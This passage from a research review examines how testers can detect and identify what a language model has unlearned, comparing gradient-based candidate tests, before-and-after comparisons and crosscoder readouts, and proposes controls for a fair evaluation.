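
*Compared to What?* describes a change that is easy to detect but also easy to attribute to the wrong target. The experiment used 156 invented people, each with one of 12 birth cities. GPT-2 Small and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model learned the cities of 108 people, then unlearned the cities of 48 of them. The remaining 48 people, whose cities no model learned, were controls.

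Every unlearned model gave the forgotten cities much lower probabilities than a comparison model that had never learned them. But NPO also lowered the probability of the assigned city for the controls, by 10 to 17 nats. A drop of 10 nats divides a probability by about 22,000. For the forgotten people, the probability fell by a further 8 to 10 nats in GPT-2 and 13 to 32 in Qwen3. A tester who tried only one control's name would see a large drop and could wrongly conclude that the developer had targeted that person. Testers can see the extra drop only by comparing several names.

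### Testing candidates with gradients

FUMA, the benchmark from Deepak, Mou and colleagues, has the highest scores for testing a candidate. It also exists as a Stanford student project with Mou as first author. Mou and colleagues made 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B. Most had unlearned a single question-and-answer pair about an invented author or a real public figure. The abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but all the attack experiments used gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term).

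The gradient attack needs the unlearned model's weights. For each candidate question, it calculates how much small changes in the weights would change the loss (the gradient), and picks the question with the largest gradient. The main results cover 101 models with five candidates each, drawn either from all topics or from questions about the same person.

| How the attack ranks questions | Correct, all topics | Correct, same person |
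|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |
| Loss in the unlearned model | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Difference in loss between the two models | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter divided by gradient elsewhere | 99% | 99% |

Only the last of these attacks reaches 99%, and it relies on how the developer trained the model. The unlearning used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains an adapter, a product of two small matrices, so that the layer applies $W + BA$. For a token whose vector on arriving at the matrix is $a$, with $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for $B$ is

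$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = g\,(Aa)^\top.$$

It is large when $A$ responds strongly to $a$. After 600 passes over one question, the adapter presumably responds most strongly to that question and others like it. Dividing by the gradient in the remaining weights corrects for questions that produce large gradients everywhere.

Mou and colleagues instead emphasise a sharp local bump that unlearning leaves in the loss around the target question. Their measurements support this only weakly. Curvature at the target was about the same as at the other candidates before unlearning and averaged 0.24 standard deviations higher afterwards. A difference that small couldn't by itself pick the right question 99% of the time.

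The attack also works on models that have forgotten almost nothing. Mou and colleagues saved a model every 100 passes, from 100 to 900, and the ratio ranked the target first every time. Yet models with fewer than 600 passes tended to keep giving the original answer, and one still gave an invented author's correct birthplace at 600. The attack therefore identifies the question that training concentrated on, whether or not the model lost the answer. This can show what a developer wanted to remove, but it can't confirm that the removal succeeded.

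### What the tester has to know

FUMA's tester knows that unlearning took place and that exactly one question on the list was the target. The tester has the wording of that question but not its answer, and can tell the adapter apart from the other weights. If the developer merged the adapter into the main weights before release, the tester couldn't calculate the ratio directly. Someone with the original model could subtract the weights and try to reconstruct an adapter from the difference, but Mou and colleagues didn't test this. They varied the adapter's size and found no clear effect, which they take as a sign that the attack would extend to ordinary fine-tuning. I find this unconvincing, because an adapter of any size is still separate from the rest of the model.

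Unlike the adapter attack, the difference in loss uses the original model. It performs much worse than the adapter ratio but better than the loss in the unlearned model alone, so having both models helps.

Other researchers have found the same advantage in different settings. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) queries a model before and after unlearning to infer whether a given text was unlearned. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing the two versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B revealed more than ordinary membership inference, which queries only the original model to test whether a text was in its training data. In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues use internal features such as attention and output scores to classify an item as retained, forgotten or never seen. The "never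 seen" group is useful because a model may fail on a question whose answer it never knew.

All these methods start from a text or question that someone supplies.

### Why a list makes the task so much easier

The information each task requires gives a rough idea of the gap between them. Telling an original model from an unlearned one takes at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Picking one of five equally likely candidates takes 2.3 bits, and picking one of 2,878 takes 11.5. Naming the topic takes no fixed number of bits, because nobody has listed the possible topics or how likely each one is.

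Mou and colleagues use the label "no candidates given" for their two-stage search of those 2,878 questions about 200 public figures, although the list always contained the answer. The search put the right question first in 90% of 30 models, compared with 0.03% for guessing. This impressive result suggests that a tester can search a large list in stages. However, the questions are about the people whose names the attack ranks first, so a target question and its topic have a lot in common. A topic word such as "biology" might produce a much weaker signal in a model that had unlearned one laboratory method.

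The target is harder to pick out of a longer list. With five candidates, its score was on average 31% above that of the highest-scoring other candidate. With 1,000, it was 12% above, although the attack still picked the right question 98% of the time. If the gap kept shrinking by the same amount with each doubling of the list, it would disappear at around 30,000 candidates. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the attack would struggle to search a whole encyclopedia, which can have millions of articles.

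A list that omits the target can point confidently to the wrong topic. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reads from a model's internal state whether it recognises correct answers. In one run, the researchers unlearned only cybersecurity:

| Subject | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | not given | 0.34 |
| Biology | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.51 |

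The score for cybersecurity fell below 0.42, the level for items the model didn't know, so a tester who listed all three subjects would choose correctly. A tester who listed only biology and chemistry would see both scores fall and would probably choose chemistry. The drop in scores was also less selective in models that other groups had unlearned, which had forgotten more than they should have.

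*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) shows that an attacker with access to the original and unlearned versions of a model can infer the labels of removed training samples. A classifier's fixed set of labels gives the attacker a complete list of candidates, but a language model has no equivalent set of topics.

Testing could still make naming easier by checking a naming method's guesses. If a crosscoder or the activation difference lens suggested 50 topics, an investigator could write questions about each one and run a candidate test on it. The naming method would then only have to include the right topic among the 50. The test would have to be reliable for the unlearning method used, and FUMA's 99% applies to gradient difference with a separate adapter.

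### A fair test of naming

A convincing test of naming would need many pairs of original and unlearned models for each unlearning method. If a reader names three topics out of three, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is only 37%. For 20 out of 20, it is 86%. The topics must also differ. Testing gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on 20 topics each would take 60 pairs.

The models should also have forgotten to a similar degree, since heavy damage may make the topic easier to find. *Compared to What?*, for example, accepts a model only if accuracy on the forgotten facts is at most 15%, accuracy on the retained facts is at least 80% of what it was before, and perplexity on general text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) has risen by at most 20%. These limits ruled out many models. Gradient difference never met them on either model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3, after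 the number of training steps was raised from 600 to 1,500. Anyone planning 60 usable pairs should expect to train many more, and should report how many they discarded.

To keep the reader from guessing, the researchers could finalise its instructions and then draw topics at random from a long list of people, books and specialised subjects. They would then have to check that the original model knows each topic. Individual people and books matter most, because privacy and copyright requests are usually about them and there are too many for the reader to guess by luck.

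Invented people are even harder to guess, but the fine-tuning that teaches a model about them can leave its own trace. *Compared to What?* fine-tunes a model on the forget and retain people together. A readout such as "people and birthplaces" would therefore fit both groups, and a reader would have to name the individuals to show that it had found the forget set.

Some pairs should be controls with no unlearning, only the same number of training steps on the retain set, so that the correct answer is "no topic". The reader shouldn't know which pairs these are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* left the false story about programmers' comments out of one chart because Patchscope produced many coding tokens at the start-of-text marker, which inflated the relevance scores. If the same thing happened with a model that had unlearned computer security, those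 tokens would look like a success. Finding them in the control pairs too would show that they weren't evidence of unlearning.

A second reader should receive the same instructions and prompts but no activations, and a third should receive the readout from a different pair of models. The difference between the first reader's score and theirs shows how much the activations contribute. A grader who doesn't know which description belongs to which pair could also match 20 descriptions to 20 topics. Random matching gets one right on average, so 12 correct matches would be strong evidence that the descriptions contain information specific to their topics.

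The reader should be free to decline to answer, which makes it necessary to report precision as well as recall. Suppose there are 20 unlearned pairs and 20 control pairs:

| Reader | Topics named | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40 | 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Answers only when confident | 12 | 10 | 50% | 83% |

An investigator who can test each suggestion with little effort might prefer a reader that always names a topic, but someone who wants to accuse a company of removing a particular subject needs one that names a topic only when the evidence is strong. In both cases, the reader should give a single final answer for each pair of models, even if it has tried both signs of the difference and several layers.

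The results should also state how specific the answers were. For a novel, the levels might be "fiction", "fantasy", the title, and particular plot events. The results should include a score at each level for the reader without activations, because "fiction" is a fairly good guess for any book, but the title of a randomly chosen book is hard to guess.

### Controls in the existing experiments

The lens and crosscoder experiments had other purposes, so it would be unfair to call them failed tests of naming. Comparing them with this design shows how much each one can contribute to the question:

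| Control | Activation difference lens | *Delta-Crosscoder* | Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | None | None | Three, all with RMU |
| Many different topics | 12 among 33 models | Fewer, among 10 models | No, one standard forget set |
| Topics hard to guess | Mostly, and the agent got no hints | Similar topics to the lens | No |
| Control pairs | Broadly trained models, but none trained on unrelated text alone | Two identical copies of a model | None reported |
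| Reader without activations | Yes, with ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts | Main comparison was with other crosscoders | Partly: GPT-4o guessed from the training domain |
| Precision and recall | Share of relevant tokens, but no false-alarm rate for the agent | Count of successes | Recall only, for the unlearned models |
| Level of detail | Yes, scores from 1 to 5 | Yes, graded descriptions | Broad test subjects |

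As a test of the reader, the lens experiment comes closest to the design, and its agent and grading rubric would need only modest changes to work on unlearned models. Only the crosscoder experiment by Kassem and colleagues, among those in the table, uses unlearned models, but it lacks most of the other controls.
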